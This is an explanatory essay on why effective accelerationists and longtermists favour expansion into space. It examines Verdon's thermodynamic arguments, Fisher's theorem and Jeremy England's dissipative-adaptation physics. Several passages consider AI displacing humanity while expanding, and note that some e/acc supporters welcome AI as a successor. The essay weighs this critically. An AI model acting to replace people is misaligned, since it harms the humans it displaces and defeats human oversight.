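# Why expand into the universe? Entropy in effective accelerationism, welfare in longtermism, and what each implies for AI risk

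## What e/acc and longtermism say about expansion into space

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) and longtermism are outlooks on the far future that took hold among people who build AI or worry about it. E/acc is a movement that began online in 2022, and its members want technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. Longtermism, which comes out of academic philosophy, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Adherents of both tend to hope that civilization will spread through space, but for different reasons. The founders of e/acc argue that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that capture and use up more energy, and they want people to follow that tendency (the thermodynamic account). Most longtermists value expansion for the lives it would contain, and only if those lives are worth living (the welfarist account). The two camps also disagree,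 often bitterly, about whether advanced AI could wipe humanity out, but their different reasons for expansion may not explain that disagreement.

### The people and the texts

A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos (a play on Jeff Bezos), announced effective accelerationism in May 2022. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that he later admitted the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". The movement's earliest known text, a newsletter that four people signed with pseudonyms, dates from the same month. Beff and another founder, bayeslord, described the movement's origins in an online conversation with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). They had met in voice chats of five to twenty people at three or four in the morning, where they made fun of AI safety, the study of how AI might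 go badly wrong, and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. A friend called Zesty came up with the name, which plays on effective altruism and on the older "accelerationism" of the philosopher Nick Land, who regards capitalism as an autonomous force that is remaking society.

In that conversation, Beff, a physicist by training, said that understanding the forces behind life and intelligence had pulled him out of the kind of nihilism that starts from the thought that the universe will run down anyway. Bayeslord said that they had kept the doctrine hard to pin down, at first without meaning to, because they were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals. This turned out to leave critics less to attack, but it also means that anyone who wants to know exactly what e/acc claims has to work from short, loosely written texts. The most important, *Notes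 on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord 2022), came out two months after the announcement and argues from the physics of energy that people should help civilization grow.

In December 2023 Forbes revealed, against his will, that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon. A media forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver had compared the two voices and found a match. Verdon had worked on quantum computing at Google and then co-founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips and has raised about $14 million, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

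William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. Until then people had mostly spoken of "x-risk reduction", meaning the reduction of existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of what the future could be worth. The forum post *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet* points out that Derek Parfit had already discussed human extinction and the value of far future lives in *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. The basic reasoning, according to *Introduction to longtermism*, is that future people matter, that there could be a vast number of them, and that what we do now may predictably affect how their lives go. Strong longtermism is the bolder claim that the long-term future is the most important feature of our most important choices today.

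These definitions don't mention welfare. But wanting the future to go well requires some idea of what "well" means, and most longtermists write as welfarists, who hold that how good an outcome is depends only on how well the lives in it go. A longtermist could also value knowledge or beauty for its own sake, whether or not it makes anyone's life better. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that their case survives several changes in the theory of what makes outcomes better, and they outline a parallel argument for people who doubt that outcomes alone determine what we ought to do.

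Longtermists do not have to favour expansion either. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it, so a new star system full of happy people is a gain. On a person-affecting view, what matters is the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway, and creating extra happy people is not in itself a gain. Southan (2022) notes that philosophers dispute whether adding good lives makes the world better. Greaves and MacAskill do not need that premise, since one can also aim to raise the average well-being of a large population that will exist in any case. The moral case for settling space usually relies on something closer to the total view. MacAskill makes this case in *What We Owe the Future*, where he writes that a civilization "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good", provided the people in it are sufficiently well off. The whole welfarist account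 depends on that condition.

### Entropy in a cup of coffee

A cooling cup of coffee illustrates the physics behind the thermodynamic account. A quarter of a litre of coffee at 80 °C, left in a room at 20 °C, gives off about 63 kilojoules of heat as it cools, and nobody has ever seen that heat flow back from the room into the coffee. The reason is statistical. The temperatures we observe are compatible with an enormous number of arrangements of the molecules in the coffee and the room, and far more arrangements fit cool coffee in a very slightly warmer room than fit hot coffee in a cool one. Entropy measures the number of arrangements through Boltzmann's formula, S = k ln W, where S is entropy, W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant. Because molecules jostle at random, they almost always end up in the state with the most arrangements. This is why entropy almost never falls in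 an isolated system, which is the second law of thermodynamics.

The coffee's entropy falls by about 195 joules per kelvin, but the room's rises by about 214, so the total rises by about 19. Order can therefore increase in one place without violating the second law. A refrigerator, a tree or a city can stay orderly as long as it raises the entropy of its surroundings by more than it lowers its own.

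Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. A perfect engine running between the hot coffee and the cool room could have turned about 5.7 of those 63 kilojoules into work, enough to lift an adult about eight metres. Once the coffee is cold, all the energy still exists, spread through the room, but none of it can lift anything. Physicists call this conversion of free energy into heat "dissipation". The heat death that troubled the young Verdon is the end of this process across the universe, when no free energy is left anywhere. The second law fixes the direction of change but not its speed, so it applies equally to coffee cooling slowly in a vacuum flask and quickly in an open mug.

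The Kardashev scale, which Nikolai Kardashev devised in 1964, ranks civilizations by the energy they use. In Carl Sagan's version, a Type I civilization uses about 10¹⁶ watts (a planet's energy), Type II 10²⁶ (a star's) and Type III 10³⁶ (a galaxy's). According to the figures in *How to Get to Tomorrow*, humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, a five-hundredth of what Type I requires.

Verdon describes the practical aim of e/acc as "climbing the Kardashev gradient". Longtermists also use the Kardashev scale. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, adds a fourth type, a civilization that commands the energy of the whole universe, some 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Émile Torres, a critic of both camps, collects such parallels in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* and concludes that their quarrel is a family dispute and that they would sit about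 an inch apart on a five-foot map of ideologies. The two camps also share an ancestry. Giulio Prisco, a veteran of the technological optimism of the 1990s, wrote approvingly in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that he saw in e/acc the old hopes for mind uploading and space travel.

### Wanting the same thing for different reasons

Torres has a point about the overlap, but people can want the same thing for years before discovering that they wanted it for different reasons. Suppose Ana and Ben both want their country's economy to grow. Ana wants growth because it gives people longer and easier lives, while Ben thinks a bigger economy is good in itself. They vote for the same candidates and support the same new power stations. Then automated firms begin to trade mostly with one another, and output doubles every few years while households get poorer. Ana now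 wants to stop the growth she campaigned for, but Ben sees no reason to stop it.

Ben values growth for its own sake, so philosophers would say it has final value for him. Ana values growth only as a means to longer and easier lives, so she would lose nothing by giving it up if she found another way to achieve them. Carla, a civil servant, treats growth only as a sign of value. She watches the growth figures because, in her experience, countries with good courts and schools tend to grow. If a minister boosted the figures without improving the courts and schools, he would achieve nothing she cares about.

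Energy use can play any of these roles. For a welfarist it is a means, since good lives require energy. Someone who holds the thermodynamic account strictly gives final value to energy use or to the dissipation it leads to. A milder e/acc might regard rising energy use as a sign that civilization is in good health. These positions are easy to confuse, and one commenter in *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)* suspects that people in the movement adopted a proxy for what they care about, forgot that it was a proxy, and ended up sacrificing the original goal to it. The same commenter guesses that a committed e/acc would reply that entropy was the true goal all along, and that love and friendship are the proxies that got out of hand.

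That imagined reply is an example of teleology, which explains things by the ends they serve, as when a doctor says that the heart beats in order to move the blood. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* has a teleological flavour because it goes beyond observing that entropy rises and speaks of following the "will of the universe". Rivers run to the sea without aiming at it, so a reader could accept every physical claim in the text and still ask why a direction of change should count as a purpose, and why anyone should share it.

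Few people hold the thermodynamic account in a pure form, and even Verdon does not. Torres quotes him on spreading "the light of consciousness to the stars", which sounds much more like a concern with minds than with energy. In the 2023 conversation, Andreessen argued for acceleration because half a century of stagnation had left people much worse off than they could have been, and asked whether that was e/acc. "Nailed it," Beff answered. Andreessen's argument contains no thermodynamics, and a welfarist could accept it. The contrast between the two accounts is therefore between lines of reasoning, and it does not show who believes what.

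### What people value and what they expect

Effective accelerationists and longtermists disagree about an AI that might replace or kill people. Their different reasons for wanting expansion may not be the cause, because people who agree completely about what is good can still disagree about what will happen.

Torres considers the difference in forecasts the more significant one. Verdon gives an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that matches people in all areas) a "zero or near zero probability", while many longtermists think one could plausibly happen within decades. A person with thoroughly longtermist values and Verdon's forecast would see little point in slowing AI down for safety. The founders of e/acc do not reject all safety work, however. The New Atlantis reports that bayeslord has called alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people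 intend, valuable "reliability engineering". Someone could also combine e/acc's values with serious concern about AI risk. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Where is this all heading*, an admirer of e/acc's physics takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously *because of* his affinity with the movement. He is an imperfect example, since he denies that rearranging matter is an end in itself and so has already dropped the strict thermodynamic account.

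Contributors to a forum thread, *What is up with e/acc*, disagree about what e/acc supporters typically believe. One thinks that most simply like new technology, consider a rogue AI vanishingly unlikely, and see those who want to slow AI much as they would see people who wanted to delay penicillin. Another replies that many are drawn to the idea of AI as humanity's successor. Neither gives figures, but the difference matters because evidence that AI is dangerous should sway the first group, who disagree with longtermists about facts, whereas people who welcome a successor may see that evidence as good news.

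Arguments about e/acc often shift between what will happen and what would be good. A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc* complains that when he asks why the universe's direction should be good, he is told that fighting the universe is pointless, which answers a question about value with a forecast. Mother Jones likewise describes e/acc's fans as believing that faster innovation is both inevitable and a moral good. If faster innovation were strictly inevitable, there would be little reason to found a movement in its favour.

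The two accounts can be told apart by comparing what they imply about the same outcomes. If AI stays under control and helps people settle the galaxy, that is a success on both accounts. If AI kills everyone and then breaks down, that is a disaster on both, because the stars' energy goes uncaptured and future lives are never lived. The accounts differ only if AI displaces humanity and keeps expanding, using more energy than we ever would. On the strict thermodynamic account, nothing has gone wrong. For a welfarist, it depends on whether anyone inside the machines has a life that is going well. If so, someone who holds the total view might even count the change as a gain, while someone with a person-affecting view would still object on behalf of the people who died.

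## The 2022 e/acc notes: from the second law to a duty to accelerate

Whether e/acc should welcome a galaxy of machines without people depends on what its founders value, which they explain most fully in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They call the text "quickly put together", and Verdon later told Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that he had worked on it in his last two weeks of holiday before founding Extropic. So it would be unfair to hold them to every word, but their points form an argument with seven steps.

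1. Life began through dissipative adaptation, a process that the physicist Jeremy England proposed. Matter rearranges itself so as to draw energy from its surroundings, keep its form and copy itself. (Describes.)
2. Futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy are exponentially more probable. (Describes a supposed law, and predicts from it.)
3. Evolution is a special case of this, because more copies use more free energy. Intelligence is the same adaptation at a faster pace, since it finds patterns that lead to resources, and consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale. (Describes, though the authors only "posit" the part about consciousness.)
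4. Firms, states and other groups are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism steers resources to the ones that are useful to civilization as a whole, which makes it a form of intelligence. (Describes.)
5. Markets with plenty of variation and competition find useful things better than central control does. (Predicts.)
6. Higher forms of intelligence will win out, and a civilization that tries to stay as it is will fail. (Predicts.)
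7. People should help the process along by leaving new technologies to the market, building minds that do not depend on biology, and going after the energy beyond the solar system. (Prescribes.)

The numbering does not come from the notes. Their prescription, to speed the process up, appears right after the point about capitalism and before the argument against central control.

The word "should" occurs only three times in the notes. Once it reports what opponents think. The other two times it is tied to a purpose: hierarchies should keep adapting in order to capture more utility, and people should seek new energy in order to preserve life and intelligence. These statements give a reason to act only to someone who already shares the purpose, and the notes give no argument for the underlying aim. According to the notes, e/acc "aims to follow" the will of the universe and is about having faith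 in the process of adaptation. Steps 1 to 6 give someone who lacks that faith no reason to acquire it, a gap familiar to philosophers since David Hume. Steps 1 and 2 also depend on a hypothesis that England limits to certain conditions, and the notes omit those conditions.

### Fisher's theorem and the case for variance

Step 5 relies more on biology than on physics. Verdon and bayeslord cite the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. In their version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They conclude that a society should encourage variance "in all variables".

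There is a simple case in which their version is exactly right. Suppose that an economy contains several types of firm, that type *i* has a share *pᵢ* of it, and that each type always grows at its own rate *rᵢ*. The average growth rate is r̄ = Σ *pᵢrᵢ*. Types that grow faster than average gain share, at the rate d*pᵢ*/dt = *pᵢ*(*rᵢ* − r̄). The average therefore changes at the rate

dr̄/dt = Σ *pᵢrᵢ*(*rᵢ* − r̄) = Var(*r*).

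A wider spread of growth rates can make the average rise faster. If half the economy grows at 1 per cent a year and half at 5 per cent, the average is 3 per cent and initially rises by 0.04 percentage points a year. If the two rates are −1 and 7 per cent, the average is still 3 per cent, but it initially rises four times as fast.

It does so because each type keeps its growth rate forever. Organisms that reproduce sexually do not work like that, and Fisher's theorem concerns only the *additive genetic variance* in fitness, the part that comes from genes whose effects add up and that parents therefore reliably pass on. Suppose a gene comes in two equally common versions. People who carry one of each have a fitness of 1, and people who carry two alike have a fitness of 0.9. (The sickle-cell gene works roughly like this where malaria is common, since one copy protects against malaria and two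 cause severe illness.) Half the population has a fitness of 1 and half 0.9, so there is plenty of variance. But two parents with the best combination pass it on to only half their children, on average. The additive variance is zero, and the population's average fitness stays at 0.95.

Luck also creates this useless kind of variance. If a firm doubled in size because a rival's factory burned down, it has no method for others to copy. Variance in fitness also differs from variance in anything else. A law against cars without brakes reduces the variety of cars but immediately improves the average car.

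"Fitness" in the theorem also means success at leaving copies, whatever their merits. A firm that grows by dumping waste in a river is fit in this sense. The theorem does not imply that average fitness will rise. George Price showed in 1972 that it isolates the effect of natural selection while holding the environment fixed, and the environment often gets worse, partly because rivals improve too.

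Verdon still makes this argument. He said on Manifold in 2026 that variance limits how fast a population can adapt, and he mentioned Fisher again. Hsu replied that people who fear AI would take as much variance as they could get, provided the chance of something going very badly wrong for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because disruptive inventions come from the same extremes. He may be right that regulators can't tell in advance which extreme they are cutting off. But Fisher's theorem doesn't support him, because it describes a population in which the winners replace the losers, and a disaster that strikes everyone at once leaves no winners to do so.

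The notes contain better arguments against central control that don't depend on a theorem. Information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy. Planners use crude models of systems too complex to predict, and anyone who corrupts the few people at the top captures the whole system. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, Verdon compares this last point with quantum computers, which spread information over many parts so that damage to one part does not destroy it. These are claims about how institutions behave, and a welfarist could accept all of them without relying on any claim about dissipation.

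### What counts as good in the notes

The notes are less clear about the purpose of this adaptation. Near the beginning, the authors write that matter captures free energy and converts it "to more entropy". Later, when they describe the "will of the universe", they write that civilizations convert free energy "to utility". They do not define utility. Economists use the word for how far people get what they prefer, but the authors also write "utility/energy", as if the two were much the same. In other points, the goal is the growth of civilization, the amount of intelligence in the universe, or the spread of "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars.

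These goods often occur together, but one can easily occur without another. A one-kilowatt fan heater and a one-kilowatt rack of computers in a room at 20 °C both produce about 3.4 joules per kelvin of entropy every second, but only the computers do anything that resembles thinking. A more efficient chip that did the same calculations on a tenth of the power would produce as much intelligence and a tenth of the entropy. Anyone who wants to act on the notes has to know whether that chip is an improvement, and the answer depends on which of four readings of them is correct.

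Oil companies burn off some natural gas at the wellhead because they cannot sell it. In a power station, the same gas would light homes and run computers. Nearly all that electricity would also end up as heat, so the entropy produced would be about the same.

If *entropy has final value*, the flare does as much good as the power station. The notes come closest to this view when they call it "more optimal" for more entities to turn free energy into entropy faster, although they add "thermodynamically speaking". On this view, we would have to produce as much entropy as possible over the whole future. We might not have to burn everything now, since a civilization that uses its gas cleverly may one day be able to dissipate the energy of stars. But civilization would matter only for as long as nothing dissipated energy better. A commenter in *C: You heard it, e/acc isn't about maximizing entropy*,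 discussing a debate between Verdon and the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, asks about a collapse of the false vacuum. In this hypothetical event, empty space would drop to a lower energy state, destroying everything in its path and dissipating an enormous amount of free energy. The commenter thinks the question is fair because the theorem on which Verdon relies concerns the entropy produced, with no exceptions for awkward cases.

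Perhaps *entropy production is only a sign of what has value*, as growth figures were for Carla, the civil servant. The notes describe "greater and smarter civilizations" that are better at finding free energy, which can be taken to mean that energy use shows how well a civilization is doing. The flare would then count for nothing, because it raises energy use without making the civilization any better off. We would have to treat energy use as a sign of something else we care about, and ignore it whenever the two diverged. The weakness of this interpretation is that it leaves that something else undefined.

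One obvious reading is that *intelligence or consciousness has final value*. The authors want to preserve the "very special state of matter that is life and intelligence", and they expect consciousness to need a non-biological substrate to reach the stars. They also assure readers that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, which suggests that they care about consciousness, although this assurance appears in a list of replies to critics and may address the critics' worries more than their own. On this reading, the flare is entirely wasteful, and the power station is good to the extent that it supports minds. We would have to spread minds, human or not, and use energy sparingly. We would also have to decide between intelligence and consciousness, because someone who valued only intelligence would be content for unconscious intelligences to win.

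On the remaining reading, *the physics only predicts which cultures will survive*. The notes say that nature will "statistically" favour higher intelligence, and that an adaptive system will in time outperform a static one. Someone who reads them this way can predict that countries that flare their gas will fall behind countries that use it, and not think this is a pity. This reading requires nothing of people who do not mind disappearing, so a monastery could accept all of these forecasts and carry on as before.

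No single reading of what the authors value fits the whole text. The opening points suggest they value entropy, and the case against planners suggests they value survival, but the practical recommendations make most sense if they value minds. The authors never recommend waste, and someone who wanted entropy for its own sake would hardly care whether the things that reached the stars were conscious.

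### How Verdon has restated the physics

In a three-hour interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Verdon made remarks that support every reading. He said that the universe "wants to produce more entropy", and that people are far better at this than a rock of similar mass. He called physical energy an objective measure of a civilization's progress, unlike "hedons", the units of pleasure that he believes effective altruists want to maximize. He also said that consciousness is precious and that there is a responsibility to spread it in order to preserve it. When Fridman worried about reducing human life to an equation, Verdon replied that he was making a statistical statement about the future, and added that people have to obey gravity even if they don't believe in it.

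He also gave Fridman two reasons that do not come from physics. The first was that the adaptation that produced us "is good and we should keep it going", which he called the core thesis of e/acc. This is a value judgement in favour of a process, whatever the process leads to. The second was a responsibility to the future people whom a larger civilization could support. Many longtermists would give the same reason, and on the total view it is a good argument for expansion.

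He prefers energy to pleasure as a measure partly because he thinks it is hard to manipulate. He told Fridman that the value of money changes and that someone who scrolls through TikTok all day would score well on hedons, whereas there are "not many ways to game" energy. But a government could raise its score by leaving every heater in the country running, even though it cannot print joules. The gas flare also raises the score, though nobody lights it for that purpose.

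Verdon appeared on the Bankless podcast in February 2024. The episode, *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (Adams and Hoffman, 2024), has a chapter on thermodynamics and life, and later ones on "Maximizing Human Happiness?" and "Cancer Also Grows?". The cancer question is a good one because a tumour captures energy and grows faster than the tissue around it, so a measure that rewarded growth alone would rank it above a healthy liver. A measure that rewards how long something lasts does better, because the tumour dies with its host.

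By 2026 Verdon had put "persistence" at the centre of his account. He debated the physics with Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in a recording that a16z crypto released in March, and explained it at length in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, which Hsu published in July. In the physics chapter, which starts at 47:17, he argues that things last by capturing free energy, and that knowledge and intelligence are good because they help with this. He measures a civilization's success on the Kardashev scale. In his view, pleasure and pain are the brain's rough guesses about its chances of persisting. Pain warns of danger, and a break-up hurts because it makes a person less likely to pass on their genes or ideas. Verdon thinks people should stop chasing these "biased and noisy" guesses and aim at persistence itself.

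This is very close to the forum commenter's imagined reply about love and friendship, with persistence in place of entropy. But even if pain evolved as a warning, it does not follow that pain is bad only when there is something to warn about. People who have lost a leg sometimes feel agony in the missing foot. That pain does not warn of any danger to the foot, but they still have good reason to want it to stop. Verdon does not consistently dismiss suffering. He said on Manifold that suffering is not "an objective thing" in physics, but a little later he said that we should avoid causing it unnecessarily on the way to the future.

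The physics in this version has a weak joint. Verdon connects persistence with energy through the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who argues that living things act so as to avoid surprises. Friston also uses the term "free energy", but for a different quantity. In thermodynamics, free energy is *F* = *U* − *TS*, where *U* is a system's energy, *T* its temperature and *S* its entropy. Friston's free energy is a statistical quantity,

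*F* = −ln *p*(*o*) + *D*,

where *p*(*o*) is the probability that the brain's model of the world gives to what the senses register, and *D*, which is never negative, measures how far the brain's current beliefs fall short of the best ones the model allows. Verdon wants civilization to *capture* as much thermodynamic free energy as it can, but Friston's organisms try to make their kind of free energy as *small* as possible. Verdon says only that the two go together. He is working with people from Friston's circle on papers that may show it, but there are awkward cases. Cyanobacteria have lasted for more than two billion years on a trickle of sunlight, and they have done it without climbing the Kardashev scale.

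It is also unclear what has to persist, a difficulty Verdon recognizes. He told Hsu that a species that never changes will eventually be unfit for its surroundings, while one that changes fast loses "mutual information" with its origins, meaning that its later state reveals less and less about where it began. He wants to maximize the "coherence time of civilization" and to be impartial about it. But if machines replaced humanity and lasted for a billion years, someone would have to decide whether our civilization had persisted or had ended early and left a successor. We could use physics to measure how much the two have in common, but not to decide how much is enough for them to count as the same civilization.

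Verdon no longer treats entropy as the goal, if he ever did. In 2026 he states a version of the second reading, in which persistence is what has value and energy use is the sign of it. Yet near the end of the same interview, when he explains why he builds chips, he says that intelligence is "the ultimate good". He calculates a civilization's intelligence as its power multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt, and he speaks of raising intelligence per watt 10,000-fold.

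These two standards can give very different scores. Carl Sagan turned the Kardashev types into a continuous scale with the formula *K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6)/10, where *P* is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives a score of 0.73. If all our power went into thinking, a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency would add as much intelligence as a 10,000-fold increase in power. The increase in power would raise our score to 1.13, past Type I, but the gain in efficiency would leave it at 0.73. The efficient chips that Verdon most hopes for would therefore not count as progress on the measure he recommends for civilization until people used them to capture more energy.

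## Jeremy England's dissipative adaptation: what the physics shows

Verdon has changed his account of what a civilization should maximize, but the claim that nature favours systems that consume a lot of energy still needs a physical basis. The e/acc notes take that basis from Jeremy England. According to Inference's *Jeremy England*, he taught physics at MIT from 2011 to 2019, where his group studied how matter organizes itself in lifelike ways. He has since worked at Georgia Tech and on AI at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. In his papers, England starts from an exact relation between heat and probability and derives from it the minimum heat released in making a copy. He then adds a looser argument about which structures tend to form, and the e/acc notes depend on that argument.

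### Running the film backwards

A billiard ball rolls across a table and stops, because friction has turned its motion into heat in the cloth. Newton's laws allow the reverse, in which the molecules of the cloth happen to push together and send the ball back, but nobody will ever see it. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks published an exact relation that tells us how much less likely the reverse is:

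P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Δ*S*/*k*) = exp(*Q*/*kT*).

Here Δ*S* is the entropy that the process adds to its surroundings, *Q* is the heat it releases into them and *T* is their temperature. At room temperature, *kT* is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly the energy of a random molecular collision. P(reverse) is the probability that the system retraces its path if it starts where it ended, with every velocity reversed. If an outside force was pushing on the system, the force's changes over time must also be reversed.

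A molecule that releases 5 *kT* of heat as it changes shape is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to follow that path as to retrace it. A 170-gram billiard ball that starts at one metre per second releases about 2 × 10¹⁹ *kT* before it stops, so the odds against the rewind are e to the power of 2 × 10¹⁹. (The billiard table comes from *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about e/acc's use of England.)

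Crooks's relation compares a path with its reverse. It does not compare two different outcomes, such as a ball stopping near the cushion and one stopping in the middle, so it is not enough to determine which of two futures is more probable.

### The minimum heat for making a copy

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied the relation to things that copy themselves. "One bacterium in a flask" and "two bacteria in a flask" each cover an enormous number of molecular arrangements. When England averaged over all the paths from the first condition to the second, Crooks's equation became an inequality:

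*Q*/*T* + Δ*S*ᵢₙₜ ≥ *k* ln[P(one → two) / P(two → one)].

*Q* is now the average heat, and Δ*S*ᵢₙₜ is the change in entropy inside the flask. Suppose that a replicator copies itself at a rate *g*, and that a new copy falls back into the raw materials it came from at a rate *d*. Over a short time the two probabilities are proportional to *g* and *d*, so

*Q*/*T* + Δ*S*ᵢₙₜ ≥ *k* ln(*g*/*d*).

If copying is 1,000 times as fast as reversion, each copy must produce at least 6.9 *k* of entropy. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle rederived the underlying relation from deterministic dynamics in *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) and considered England's reasoning a serious analysis built on credible principles.

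England concluded that if two replicators are equally durable and equally well ordered, the one that gives off more heat has the potential to grow faster. But the bound depends only on the ratio of *g* to *d*, so a replicator that both copies itself and falls apart ten times as fast has the same minimum heat and grows ten times as fast. England noted that one way to outgrow other replicators is therefore to be simpler and wear out sooner. His example is a self-replicating RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and takes about four years to decay in water. He put its minimum heat at 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts some 30 million years, which would raise the minimum to 16, so it could not copy itself as fast as the RNA by the same reaction.

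He also applied the bound to the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which divides in about 20 minutes and contains some 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together. He estimated the chance of two bacteria turning back into one by using an event that should be more likely, in which every peptide bond in a cell breaks on its own. A single bond takes about 600 years to break this way. This gave a minimum of about 42 *kT* of heat per bond, and real cells growing at full speed give off 220 *kT*, less than six times as much. Putting the molecules in order accounts for at most 10 *kT* per bond, so most of the minimum comes from how unlikely the new cell is to fall apart again.

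It does not follow that bacteria maximize the heat they give off. A bacterium that burned more sugar would give off more heat without growing faster. MIT News' *how quickly can a bacterium grow* reports that England's result suggests bacteria could grow much faster without breaking the second law. He thinks evolution is unlikely to push them to that limit, because copying themselves is only one of the things they must do.

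Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, has since challenged the figure of six. He accepts the general inequality but argues that *g* and *d* can't be ordinary rates of growth and decay. A replicator multiplies because turning food into copies lowers free energy. Turning a copy back into the same food would raise it, so that can't also happen at a steady rate per replicator. Real bacteria die by a different route and leave waste, so their death rate doesn't show how much entropy is produced in making them. Using the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about one in 2,000 per generation, Kolchinsky gets a minimum of 7.6 *k* of entropy per cell. England estimates that a dividing cell actually produces 3.3 × 10¹¹ *k*, some 50 billion times as much, so the bound holds in this case but is of almost no use to a biologist. For RNA the bound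 may even fail. England assumed that RNA would revert to its raw materials more slowly than water breaks it down, but chemists have seen it revert at a minute per link when one of the by-products is plentiful.

### Comparing two futures

The argument that e/acc needs is in a later paper. Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, ask which of two outcomes is more probable when an outside source of energy, the "drive", keeps acting on a system. The drive might be sunlight or a shaking hand. Crooks's relation and the conservation of energy are enough to derive the answer in its simplest form, for two single arrangements A and B that the system can reach from the same start in the same time:

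ln[P(A)/P(B)] = (*E*_B − *E*_A)/*kT* + ln[*R*_A/*R*_B] + (*D*_A − *D*_B).

The first term is about *energy*. Other things being equal, matter settles into states of lower energy, as it does without any drive.

*R* in the second term is the probability of returning to the start when the drive is reversed. An outcome is more likely if it is *easier* to undo, just as a low mountain pass makes a valley easier both to leave and to enter.

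The third term is about the *work absorbed* from the drive on the way to each outcome, which ends up as heat in the surroundings once we allow for any change in energy. If the system always absorbs the same work *w* on the way to A, then *D*_A is simply *w*/*kT*. This is the term behind the phrase "dissipative adaptation". (For groups of arrangements there is also a term for disorder, which favours the larger group.)

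In the 2014 preprint of the paper, Perunov and colleagues illustrate the third term with a particle in the middle of three hollows. Suppose the hollows have the same energy and the barriers between them are 10 *kT* high. Without a drive, the particle is equally likely to hop left or right. A drive then makes the left hollow and the left barrier rise and fall together by 5 *kT*. When they are low, the particle has to climb only 5 *kT* to go left, and it lands 5 *kT* below where it started, giving off the difference as heat. Over a whole cycle, it hops left about 27 times as often as right. The two side hollows still have the same average energy, and they are equally hard to leave because the left barrier always stays 10 *kT* above its hollow.

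The paper calls this a contrivance, since the drive had to be designed to leave the second term alone. Otherwise, the second term can cancel the third. Suppose a molecule under a flickering light can fold into shape A or shape B, which have the same energy. The light does 10 *kT* of work on the way to A and 2 *kT* on the way to B, so the third term favours A by a factor of e⁸, about 3,000. But A lies behind a higher barrier, so the chance of unfolding again in the same time is 1 in 3 million for A and 1 in 1,000 for B. The two effects cancel, and each shape has about a 0.7 per cent chance of forming. If the chance of unfolding from A were only 1 in 30 million, the molecule would end up in B ten times as often as in A, even though A dissipates five times as much.

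The third term, *D*, is −ln⟨exp(−*w*/*kT*)⟩, where the angle brackets stand for an average over all the ways of reaching the outcome. Because of the exponential, *D* is large only if almost all of those routes absorb a lot of energy. If every route to A absorbs 10 *kT*, then *D* is 10, which makes A about 22,000 times as likely as an equally accessible outcome that absorbs nothing. If half the routes absorb 20 *kT* and half absorb none, the mean is still 10 *kT*, but *D* falls to 0.7 and A is only twice as likely. Perunov and colleagues add that much of the heat in a driven system comes from cycling through the same states, which contributes nothing to the third term. By their own account, therefore, maximizing average dissipation is not a way to predict what will happen.

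The formula is hard to use for new predictions because calculating *R* requires the rates of all the possible transitions, and Perunov and colleagues admit that anyone who knew those rates might as well simulate the whole system. They offer a plausibility argument instead. A large collection of particles has so many possible arrangements that, even among those that are equally disordered and equally easy to reach, some will absorb far more work than others, and the likely outcomes should look as if they had been selected for absorbing work reliably. This may well be true of many systems, but "equally easy to reach" is a large assumption. A mathematics student who commented on the LessWrong essay concluded that the reversal term can easily dominate and that nobody can estimate it except in toy models. For the origin of life, the student wrote, we still have to work out the chemistry by hand.

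### Simulations, robots and quantum systems

The formula holds for every outcome, so testing dissipative adaptation requires checking whether real or simulated matter moves towards arrangements that absorb a lot of work. Two computer studies from 2017 found that simulated matter sometimes does.

Jordan Horowitz and England simulated a mixture of 25 chemicals with randomly chosen reactions between them. Outside sources of energy could strongly drive some of the reactions, but only at combinations of concentrations that a random search would hardly ever find. The mixtures ended up in strongly driven states far more often than chance would predict, although other runs settled close to equilibrium.

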